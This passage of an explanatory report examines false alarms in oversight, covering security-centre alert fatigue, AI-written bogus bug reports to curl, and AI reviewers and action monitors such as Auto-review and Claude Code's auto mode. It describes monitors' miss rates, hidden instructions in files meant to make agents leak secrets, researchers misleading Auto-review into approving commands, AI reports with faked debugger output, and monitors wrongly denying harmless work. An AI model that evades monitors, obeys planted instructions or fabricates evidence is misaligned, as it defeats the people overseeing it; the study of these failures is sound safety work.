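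Surveys like these can show how people feel about their work, but they are weak evidence of how many alerts are false. An executive may not know the number, and respondents may disagree about whether a benign trigger or a failed attack counts as false. Outsiders usually can't check the figures against real data. The *ACM Computing Surveys* review *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the field's over-reliance on proprietary datasets. The Illinois records are much better evidence, but they cover one research centre whose network is unusually open to outsiders, so a bank might get very different results.

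### Whether false alarms wear analysts down

A well-known example of alert fatigue is the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection system found the malware and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed it to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff there may have been sceptical of the alarm. That is plausible, but this case alone doesn't show that earlier false alarms were the cause.

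*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect analysts' speed and accuracy. Volunteers at a university played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Of these alarms, 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other. The second group took about 40% longer. Its members were right a median of 33% of the time when they passed an alarm on to a senior analyst, compared with 80% in the first group.

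Most of this difference comes from the mix of true and false alarms, not from worse judgment. On average, people in the first group wrongly passed on about a fifth of the false alarms. If they had judged 43 false alarms and seven true ones in the same way, about 40% of the alarms they passed on would have been true, close to the second group's average of 42%. Both groups judged about three quarters of all alarms correctly.

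The second group also caught fewer of the true alarms, 69% on average compared with 78%, but there were so few true alarms that this could be due to chance. The sessions lasted only an hour, so they couldn't show how years of false alarms affect people. Results may also differ when threats are much rarer. In an earlier study the paper cites, people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer.

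Experienced analysts can make accurate decisions without being able to explain them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees made the right decision 83% of the time but could rarely justify it correctly. This makes mistakes harder to catch, because a colleague can't check the reasoning behind a dismissed alarm. The same problem would arise in AI oversight, where a developer may want to know why a judge rejected a charge before trusting the verdict.

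### Grouping and blocking

Centres can reduce the number of alerts by writing better rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause much more work if they don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones or don't limit repeated alerts. Rules that look for a general sign of malicious behaviour also cause more work, but people write them in the hope of catching more attacks. The researchers still reduced the workload at one centre without losing coverage.

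Grouping repeated alerts can remove important details. If an outside machine scans 200 computers in Illinois, the centre's software may record one alert that doesn't list them. As a result, only 52% of the alerts identified the machine under attack. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, raising the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. But the centre deletes those logs after two years. Grouping saves time during triage, but anyone who later checks an alert may have to search the logs for its target.

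The Illinois centre also blocks some traffic automatically, and this blocking handled 45% of its alerts. The blocking rules are meant to act only on clear signs of an attack, yet about 39% of the alerts they handled were benign triggers. Some of these may have come from security companies the centre had hired to test its defences. Blocking a hired tester does little harm, but a hospital or bank could suffer a lot if its normal traffic were blocked. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automatic action that could disrupt business. Target's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off.

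### Ranking alerts by accumulated risk

Risk-based alerting gives each alert a score, and an analyst investigates only when the total for a computer or user is high enough. For instance, a PDF reader crash, a new user account or a large transfer of data out of the network may not be worth investigating alone, but if all three happen on the same computer within a day, they may indicate malware and stolen data.

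Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the idea on eight sets of alerts. They ranked all the alerts by risk instead of setting a threshold, so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. An alert scored higher if

- its rule had a high severity level,
- many other alerts concerned the same computer or user at about the same time,
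- those alerts came from many different rules,
- alerts of its type were rare, or
- it didn't recur at regular intervals, as alerts from automated routine tasks often do.

The best combination of these signs ranked a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. A random order would achieve 50%. If a centre has 10,000 alerts, ten of them true, about 800 false alerts would rank above a true one on average with the combined score, and about 2,800 with severity alone. At five minutes each, an analyst would need about 67 hours to check those 800, so even with the combined score a small team might not reach some of the true alerts. The team would often find an attack sooner than these averages suggest, because an attack may raise several alerts and the team has to notice only one.

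Companies that use risk-based alerting report large benefits. At one company, the share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%. Uetz and colleagues call such reports anecdotal. Their own test is more systematic, but most of its data came from test networks, and the attack in the one company network they describe was simulated.

The method can overlook attacks that raise few alerts. The database attack in Illinois would have scored very high because of its 1,101 alerts. But when someone used an internal account there to mine cryptocurrency, the centre's network monitor raised only one alert. A score based on the number or variety of alerts would probably have placed it near the bottom. In such cases, a rare combination of alerts may be a better sign. Yang and colleagues found unusually rare combinations in all three successful attacks they could test, although three are too few to rely on.

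### Exclusions that nobody removes

An analyst who keeps getting the same false alarm can add an exclusion, which stops a detection rule from raising an alert in those circumstances. One public rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Microsoft's antivirus program deletes and recreates some of these tasks whenever it upgrades, so each upgrade caused a false alarm. In 2022, a maintainer excluded changes made by computer accounts rather than by people. The fix was sensible, but neither the rule nor its repository includes guidance on when to reconsider it.

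In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The counts are approximate because a program identified the changes, and in a hand-checked sample, about 17% of those it found were not real exclusions.

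Adding an exclusion takes little effort, and the person dealing with the false alarms has an obvious reason to add one. Before removing one, somebody has to find out why it is there, whether the reason still applies and what now depends on it, and this is usually nobody's job. Maintainers also don't seem to take more care when a rule is the only one that detects an attack technique. A quarter of the techniques in the collection have only one such rule, and exclusions in those rules lasted about as long as in others.

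A real attack may fit an exclusion and be missed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an intruder without special privileges could meet 64% of the exclusions that depend on a file's name or location. They don't show that intruders have done so, and organizations may change the public rules before using them. But a centre that judges its rules only by the number of false alarms wouldn't notice the problem, because a missed attack doesn't trigger an alarm.

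They suggest first reviewing broad exclusions whose conditions an ordinary intruder could meet. Giving each exclusion an expiry date would also help, because a person would then have to decide whether to renew it. Some old false alarms would come back, but that may be acceptable for rules that are the only way to detect a serious attack.

### Automated triage

Machine learning can do some of the triage. The DeepCASE system groups alerts that occurred in similar circumstances, so that an analyst can judge a group at once. Ndichu and colleagues report that it reduced analysts' workload by about 90% in a test that included real company data, and that it underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Roelofs (2024) tested a model in a company with over 50,000 employees, and it detected all 592 known attacks with two false positives.

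These results are impressive, and much better than ranking alone. If the model has no blind spots among attacks like those 592, its miss rate is probably below 0.5%. But the result is weak evidence of how well it catches attacks that nobody had noticed. Systems of this kind often learn from analysts' earlier decisions, so if analysts wrongly dismissed an attack, the system learns that similar attacks are harmless. In Illinois, nearly a quarter of the alerts had no known cause even after researchers and analysts had studied them, and some of these could have been attacks.

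Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI for screening alerts and found that few tested their systems in working SOCs or against attackers who try to look harmless. Some of the reviewers had developed systems that the review covers, so their co-authors rated the evidence for those systems. In a trial with 149 novice analysts, Microsoft's AI assistant increased speed by 26% and accuracy by 7%, but Microsoft was evaluating its own product.

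Language models can also investigate alerts. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, divided the work among several calls to the same model:

1. The investigator reads the alert and a summary of the network logs, and chooses which searches to run.
2. The summarizer describes the evidence that the searches found.
3. The judge decides that the activity is malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for another round of searches. The system allows two rounds.

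This produced significantly more accurate verdicts than asking the model directly. The researchers used small models, and a commercial one cost less than ten cents per investigation, averaged over 100 investigations. Five minutes of work by an analyst paid $60 an hour costs $5. If such systems become reliable, investigating an alert could cost about as little as raising it, which would remove much of the imbalance between accuser and defender.

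The test doesn't yet establish that they are reliable. It used one vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", with logs from two half-hour periods on the same web server, one during an attack and one without. Running the system 100 times shows how consistent it is on these logs, but not how well it would handle other attacks. The models tested are also well behind the best available now, so newer models may do considerably better.

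### Accidental alarms and deliberate charges

Most false alarms in a SOC are accidents, though people can provoke them on purpose. The detector isn't rewarded when an analyst believes it, and it doesn't change its rules to exploit the analyst's weaknesses, so the same benign causes recur. In Illinois, hired security testers and failures in the logging system accounted for about three quarters of the seven million benign triggers. A few well-chosen exclusions could remove most of them. An AI accuser trained to win could respond to an exclusion by making a different false charge.

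Risk-based alerting could even help such an accuser. It treats many different alerts about one computer as evidence of an attack, which is reasonable when the alerts come from independent rules. But an AI reviewer that makes all the charges against a program can raise the program's risk score just by making more charges of more kinds. A judge using this method would have to count only charges from independent reviewers, or only those with a witness that a computer had checked.

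In other respects, SOCs have a harder job than most people who oversee AI. At Tencent, 24% of the alarms about code were true, whereas fewer than 1 in 10,000 alerts in Illinois came from a successful attack. Code reviewers can therefore tolerate a much higher rate of false alarms before the true ones become hard to find. The Illinois figures are probably a better guide to monitoring AI agents for serious misconduct, if such misconduct is rare.

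## AI-written bug reports sent to software maintainers

Unlike a detector in a security centre, a person who reports a software flaw may earn money if someone believes the report. Writing a convincing report used to take skill and many hours. Language models removed almost all of that work, but maintainers still needed an expert to check every report. This amounts to a natural experiment in making accusations much easier to produce but no easier to answer.

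### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws. A researcher, acting as the accuser, sends the project a description of a flaw, often through a platform such as HackerOne. The maintainers, who are both defender and judge, try to reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could exploit it. If they confirm it, they pay the researcher, write a fix and publish an advisory with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability.

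After a researcher does the work of searching for a flaw, the project has to do the work of checking the report, whether or not the flaw exists. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its bug reports for years. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he recalls that curl began offering bounties for reports in April 2019. They ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). By July 2025, curl's bounty program had paid over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each.

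That figure comes from Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), which also describes how reports are checked. Three or four of the security team's seven members work on each report, for 30 minutes to three hours each. Some of them may have only three hours a week for curl. If each spends an hour, a report takes about 3.5 hours of work, worth $210 at $60 an hour. The sender may have spent a few cents on a chatbot. Even a 1% chance of the smallest award is worth $5, so sending nonsense can be profitable.

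### Curl's flood of false reports

Curl received 181 reports in 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). About one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but by early 2026 Stenberg put the figure at one in 20 or 30.

Both people and AI produced worthless reports, and nobody knows exactly how many of the false ones came from AI. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that 20% of submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. In his February 2026 conference slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, he gave a range of 30% to 70% and acknowledged that the rate is hard to assess.

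The most elaborate false reports could waste the most time. In May 2025, someone reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included a demonstration, setup instructions and debugger output. But the function named in the report didn't exist, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg admitted in his talk at the FOSDEM conference, which Brockmeier's article covers, that he had spent far too much time on the report. Asking such reporters questions didn't help much, because they often pasted the question into a chatbot and sent back the answer.

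According to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025, the curl team received 12 reports on HackerOne in one week that month and confirmed none. Stenberg warns in his slides that such a flood takes time from other work, harms maintainers' sleep and mental health, and could make them reject real reports. Security teams fear this last effect, known as alert fatigue. It may have happened at Apple, where a flood of AI reports hid a real flaw in macOS, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026). Stenberg does not say how often curl rejects real reports, so the extent of this harm there remains unknown.

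### What happened when curl stopped paying

Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice that TechRadar quotes in *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. It moved its bug reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub.

During its month on GitHub, curl received only eight reports, one of them valid, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 February 2026. The 2025 average was 15 a month. But the team found GitHub's reporting system inadequate, partly because it couldn't publish invalid reports there. Stenberg writes in *curl security moves again* (2026) that curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. New reports arrived immediately, so the drop in February may have had more to do with the move to GitHub than with the end of rewards.

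By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The team confirmed 15% to 16% of the reports as vulnerabilities, and many more of the others described ordinary bugs.

Better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement in report quality than the end of bounty payments does, although ending the payments could have helped by driving away people who only wanted money. Contributors to 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all ended bounties in the same few months.

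### From false reports to true ones

The table shows how the burden changed, estimated from the curl figures and an assumed 3.5 hours of checking per report. The number for 2024 is approximate, and the last row projects the spring rate over a full year.

| Period | Reports per year | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Hours of checking per year | Hours of checking per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
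| 2024 | about 90 | about 15% | 315 | 23 |
| 2025 | 181 | about 5% | 630 | 70 |
| Spring 2026 | about 365 | 15–16% | 1,280 | 23 |

False reports tripled the work needed to find each real vulnerability. Better reports brought that work back to its old level, but total checking time still doubled. The number of reports that the team did not confirm as vulnerabilities rose from about 170 in 2025 to an annual rate of about 310. Many of these identified something worth fixing, but the team still had to determine that it wasn't a security flaw.

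A confirmed report also creates more work than a false one, because someone has to write a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw, write an advisory and keep the reporter informed. Stenberg doesn't say how long this takes. Based on the table's figures, confirmed reports took more time in total than the rest in 2025 only if each needed more than about 67 hours, including the checking. In spring 2026, the threshold was about 19 hours.

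By late May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports. In *curl up 2026 summary*, he writes that his wife is concerned about his hours and that the backlog "takes a mental toll". According to his weekly email of 18 May 2026, curl received 18 reports on one day that month, as many as it used to receive in two months. So many reports could have overwhelmed the team even if every one had been correct.

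The flaws were real but mostly minor. The curl release planned for 14 October 2026 included fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), a page of his blog. The previous release had fixed nine. One of the 22 was of high severity, the first that curl had published since October 2023. The extra work makes curl safer, but maintainers have to examine many minor flaws to find the serious one.

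Strong models can still misjudge what counts as a vulnerability. In May, someone used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan curl, and it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with only one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, which security analysts would call a benign trigger, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

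### Beyond curl

Floods of false reports haven't ended everywhere. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. It cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

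Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which fits curl's view that money attracts invented problems. But the two programmes may also differ in who reports to them and how serious a flaw has to be to qualify. Money can't be the whole explanation, since an audience member at Stenberg's talk said that reports to their project had increased by 600% although it had never offered a bounty.

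In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 public bug reports filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Two language models classified the reports, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The share of reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

Among AI-involved reports that received a clear verdict, the share judged valid rose by about five percentage points per quarter, after adjusting for the project and the role AI had played. However, the share without a clear verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. If maintainers decide the easiest cases first, the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Overall, AI-involved reports were about as likely to be valid as others from the same project and quarter.

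Maintainers took 0.46 more actions per report than they did for other reports when a person found the bug and used AI to help report it, but 0.93 fewer when AI found the bug. Most of the AI-found bugs came from reading code rather than from a failure someone had experienced. Projects closed 160 reports of AI-found bugs within 90 days, including 96 without a clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 received no comments. Some projects thus deal with volume by ignoring reports, and nobody knows how many real bugs they miss.

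### Remedies and their effect on newcomers

Curl tried several easy ways to discourage false reports. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It also banned offenders, and HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as not applicable, but users can escape both penalties by opening new accounts. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though it may also frighten honest beginners who aren't sure about a finding.

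A reputation threshold would be harder to evade. Stenberg's wish list for a reporting system includes a minimum account age and a limit on how often each person can report. An age requirement keeps out honest newcomers as well as banned users who return with new accounts, because the project can't tell them apart. A report limit is fairer to newcomers, who usually have only one report to make. But it does little against many separate abusers, and Stenberg complained that for every abuser who left there were "a thousand more".

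An entry fee would work like the deposits in blockchain disputes. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the project accepts it. The reporter would gain $10 if the report is valid and lose $10 if it isn't, so they would come out ahead on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 50%. Before AI, about one curl report in six was valid, so the average reporter would have lost nearly $7 per report. The fee would have discouraged most of the people who found curl's real flaws, at least those who cared about the money.

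Keeping the old $500 minimum reward and returning the fee for valid reports would attract more honest reporters. But a reporter with a 5% chance of success would still profit on average unless the fee exceeded about $26. Stenberg thought a fee seemed hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one. Even a small fee could exclude students or people without an international payment card.

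Ending payment doesn't stop newcomers from reporting bugs, but it removes a source of income. Stenberg expected it to put off some skilled professionals too. While Google's bounty is frozen, the company directs researchers to other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. That programme pays people to do some of the defender's work, but a newcomer who can find a flaw may not know how to fix it.

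Better evidence supports requiring a reproducible demonstration. Liu and colleagues found that AI help with reproducing and testing a bug was associated with 2.25 times the odds of a report being judged valid, while AI help with writing the report made no clear difference. For a report that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being judged valid, that corresponds to a 69% chance. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.16 to 4.38), and the association may arise because careful reporters are more likely to test their claims.

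A demonstration helps only if it works. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 explicitly AI-generated demonstrations, or 24%, compared with 5% of the others. The fake debugger output sent to curl shows why a project has to run the demonstration itself. The same is true of the witnesses that critics attach to their charges. Liu and colleagues tested their own advice by submitting 53 AI-discovered bugs, after rerunning each demonstration on the latest version of the software. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and hadn't clearly decided on the other 14. This is encouraging, but the bugs came from fuzzing, which automatically tests software with unusual inputs and tends to produce valid reports anyway.

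A newcomer who saw a crash once but can't repeat it would have nothing to submit under such a rule. AI can help by writing a test, so the rule may exclude fewer people than it used to. The rule would also exclude some real flaws that are hard to demonstrate safely.

Projects can also use AI to check incoming reports. In the 101 projects, about 25% of rejected AI-involved reports described intended behaviour and 23% fell outside the project's scope. A program that compares reports with the documentation might catch many of these. But Stenberg's slides name AI analysers that dismiss valid reports as one of the technology's drawbacks. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) notes that human reviewers often judge subtle flaws inconsistently, so a model trained on their verdicts could learn their mistakes. An honest newcomer with no reputation might then struggle to get a person to reconsider a rejected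 report.

There is still little good evidence on AI triage, although maintainers increasingly use AI in their work. The share of their replies that involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026. They used it mostly to investigate code and suggest fixes, which could reduce the work of handling both true and false reports. But even when maintainers agreed that a bug was real, they rejected about a third of the fixes that reporters proposed, so checking fixes will also take time.

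The curl project also ran AI tools on its own code, which led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. Running these tools doesn't burden newcomers. Each fix also removes something that outsiders might otherwise report, but the number of reports kept rising.

In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He ignored the one report that reached his private email. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. The pause applied equally to newcomers and experts, but anyone who found a serious flaw in July had to wait to report it, while attackers could still exploit it. When reports reopened, Stenberg said it was too early to know whether the pause had done any harm, but that he would be surprised if it had.

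### Why the cases can't settle the question

Curl changed its payments, its platform and its schedule within six months, while AI models were also improving. No similar project kept its old rules for comparison. Stenberg's survey included other projects only if their members happened to answer a question on social media, and overwhelmed maintainers have more reason to speak up. Maintainers also decide which reports count as valid, so an exhausted team that rejects good reports would make the reporters look worse than they are.

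Liu and colleagues reduce some of these problems by comparing reports within the same project and quarter. But they could identify AI use only when the discussion revealed it, and people often hide it. Their data also leave out most vulnerability reports, which reporters send privately and bounty programs pay for.

A bounty platform could run a much better test by requiring a working demonstration in a randomly chosen half of 100 projects for six months. It could then compare the hours spent, the flaws confirmed and the number of first-time reporters in each half. Experts would also have to recheck a sample of rejected reports for real flaws the projects had dismissed.

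## AI reviewers and monitors in daily use

A company that runs its own AI reviewer can decide how confident the reviewer must be before it reports a problem, which curl's maintainers couldn't do with the AI tools behind the reports they received. OpenAI's reviewer, part of its coding agent Codex, checks every code change its staff propose. By October 2025, it also checked more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

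### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's rule weighs a comment's expected benefit against the effort of checking it and the burden of false alarms, so even a correct comment may not be worth making. For example, pointing out a typo in a researcher's private notebook has almost no benefit, but the researcher still has to read the comment.

When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of open-source projects, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer read the whole codebase and run the code, which improved both precision and recall. They then trained it to leave out doubtful and unimportant findings, which lowered recall slightly. Project owners can shift this balance with written instructions, such as asking for only the most certain and critical faults.

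The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Assuming one comment per flagged change, every 100 Codex changes would get about 17 comments that lead to an edit and 19 that don't.

Authors may make an edit even when the comment is wrong, because a needless edit may take less time than a rebuttal, especially since they often have Codex make the edit. They may also ignore a correct comment. Trębacz said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found that it was right only after an hour of investigation. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. The reviewer's true precision could therefore be higher or lower than 46%.

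The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be worse at judging AI-written code. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the computation it could use in a test on known bugs, its recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. But people may also put less effort into following up comments on code they didn't write. The company considers the rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on AI-written code, even though the same underlying model writes and reviews it.

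The earlier example assumed that checking a comment takes 20 minutes and that a false alarm adds the equivalent of ten more. If 46% were the precision, the average comment would be worth checking only if a real bug would otherwise take up at least 55 minutes later. At 53%, the threshold would be 47 minutes.

The total work of checking comments may be large, but many people share it. If 36% of the 100,000 outside changes received one comment each, checking them at 20 minutes each would take 12,000 hours a day. That averages about seven minutes per change, and each author checks only the comments on their own work. At curl, by contrast, seven people had to handle everyone's reports.

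OpenAI can also spare authors some of the work of answering false alarms by giving the reviewer more computation. In the same test, a small amount of computation was enough to find many of the serious bugs, and adding more mainly reduced false alarms. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether extra computation finds new ones.

### Why training can tolerate more false alarms

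During training, an automatic checker scores the model's programs, and nobody has to read its objections. Suppose a sensitive checker rejects 95% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones, while a cautious checker rejects 70% of faulty programs and 2% of sound ones. If a program earns a point when the checker accepts it, sound programs average 0.8 points and faulty ones 0.05 under the sensitive checker, compared with 0.98 and 0.3 under the cautious one. The sensitive checker therefore separates sound programs from faulty ones by a wider margin (0.75 points against 0.68), even though it wrongly rejects ten times as many sound programs.

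The same checkers might examine 1,000 changes a day, 50 of them faulty. The sensitive one would find about 12 more faulty changes than the other, but it would raise 190 false alarms instead of 19. At 20 minutes each, the 171 extra false alarms would take people 57 hours a day to check, and the higher recall would be worth very little if people stopped reading the comments.

A checker used in training can also have information that a deployed reviewer lacks, such as the exact task requirements, and the deployed reviewer has to guess what the author intended. But false alarms are tolerable in training only if they are fairly random. If the checker always flags one sound way of writing a program, the model will learn to avoid writing programs that way. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy such a checker may write overly cautious or stylised code, so they treat training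 the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

### People who approve almost everything

Coding agents also need oversight while they work. Codex usually runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access. When an action would go beyond those limits, the user gets an approval prompt. Like an alert, the prompt marks the action as possibly harmful and requires a person to decide whether to allow it.

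Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Users may not be reading the prompts, but careful users would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. That comparison is weak evidence of inattention, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

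A study that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like alert fatigue. Some of the decline may instead occur because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects.

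People also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of staff let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python", which lets it do almost anything.

### A second agent in place of the user

Both companies now offer to replace most approval prompts with an AI reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the action based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and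 denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

This greatly reduces the burden of a false alarm. If a user spends 30 seconds on each prompt, 720 prompts take six hours, while three take a minute and a half. The reviewing agent gives a reason for each denial, and Codex continues without help more than half the time. A false denial then usually uses some computation instead of human attention, though Codex's alternative may be slower or worse than the original action.

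Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, which suggests a false denial rate of about 0.9%. The real rate may be lower, since inattentive users probably approved some actions that deserved a denial. But at a rate of 0.9%, Auto-review would have denied six or seven of the 720 requests in the sample even if all of them had been harmless, and it denied seven. The sample therefore can't show that any of these denials prevented harm.

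Trębacz and colleagues measured misses mostly on artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review missed 9.7% of cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, for example by deleting something it couldn't restore. It missed 0.7% of cases in which hidden instructions in a web page or file were meant to make the agent leak secrets or run hostile code. The researchers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they say it offers no guarantees.

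Claude Code's counterpart, auto mode, uses a two-stage classifier. According to Claude Almanac, a set of unofficial notes, the first stage is fast, errs toward blocking, and wrongly flags about 8.5% of harmless actions. The security company Backslash Security cites Anthropic's figures for the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If these figures describe the same version, the first stage would flag 850 of 10,000 harmless actions, and the second would clear all but 40. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the second stage removes false accusations before they do harm. It can be slower because it examines only what the first stage flagged.

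In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, so adding a reviewer as inattentive as these testers would have improved the result by less than one percentage point. The comparison doesn't measure false denials.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Apollo kept some attacks secret for the second test, so the improvement doesn't just come from fixing known examples.

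An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers at two universities gave the agent 128 variations on four administrative tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches of code. The variations differed in how specific the instructions were and how much damage was possible. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 dangerous actions and 22 of 111 harmless ones.

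| System | Test | Harmless actions denied | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | OpenAI's internal traffic | about 0.9% | – |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of going too far | – | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of hidden instructions | – | 0.7% |
| Auto mode | Anthropic's earlier figures | 0.4% | 17% |
| Auto mode | Commands shown to paid testers | – | 11% |
| Auto mode | Apollo's attacks, after changes | – | 7% |
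| Auto mode | Administrative tasks | 19.8% | 81.0% |

In the administrative tasks, auto mode blocked about 19% of the dangerous actions and 20% of the harmless ones, so a denial was no evidence that an action was dangerous. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. The test also focused on a known weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous. A dangerous command that is clearly unrelated to the task, like those in the study with paid testers, is easier to recognize than one that deletes one more branch than the user intended.

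Records of real use are harder to interpret than these tests. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The software company Gusto reports a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work. But if each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being denied, a session with 26 such actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false denial. All of Gusto's denials could therefore be false, and someone would have to examine a sample of them to find out.

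The companies also have a reason to choose tests that favour their own products. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks with hidden instructions ten times each. No attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic had no access to the attacks, but Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older Claude model. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

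### When a monitor stops the work

A false alarm does more harm if it ends a task than if it only causes a detour. OpenAI gave its long-running agents a monitor that checks their actions as a whole, because a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often.

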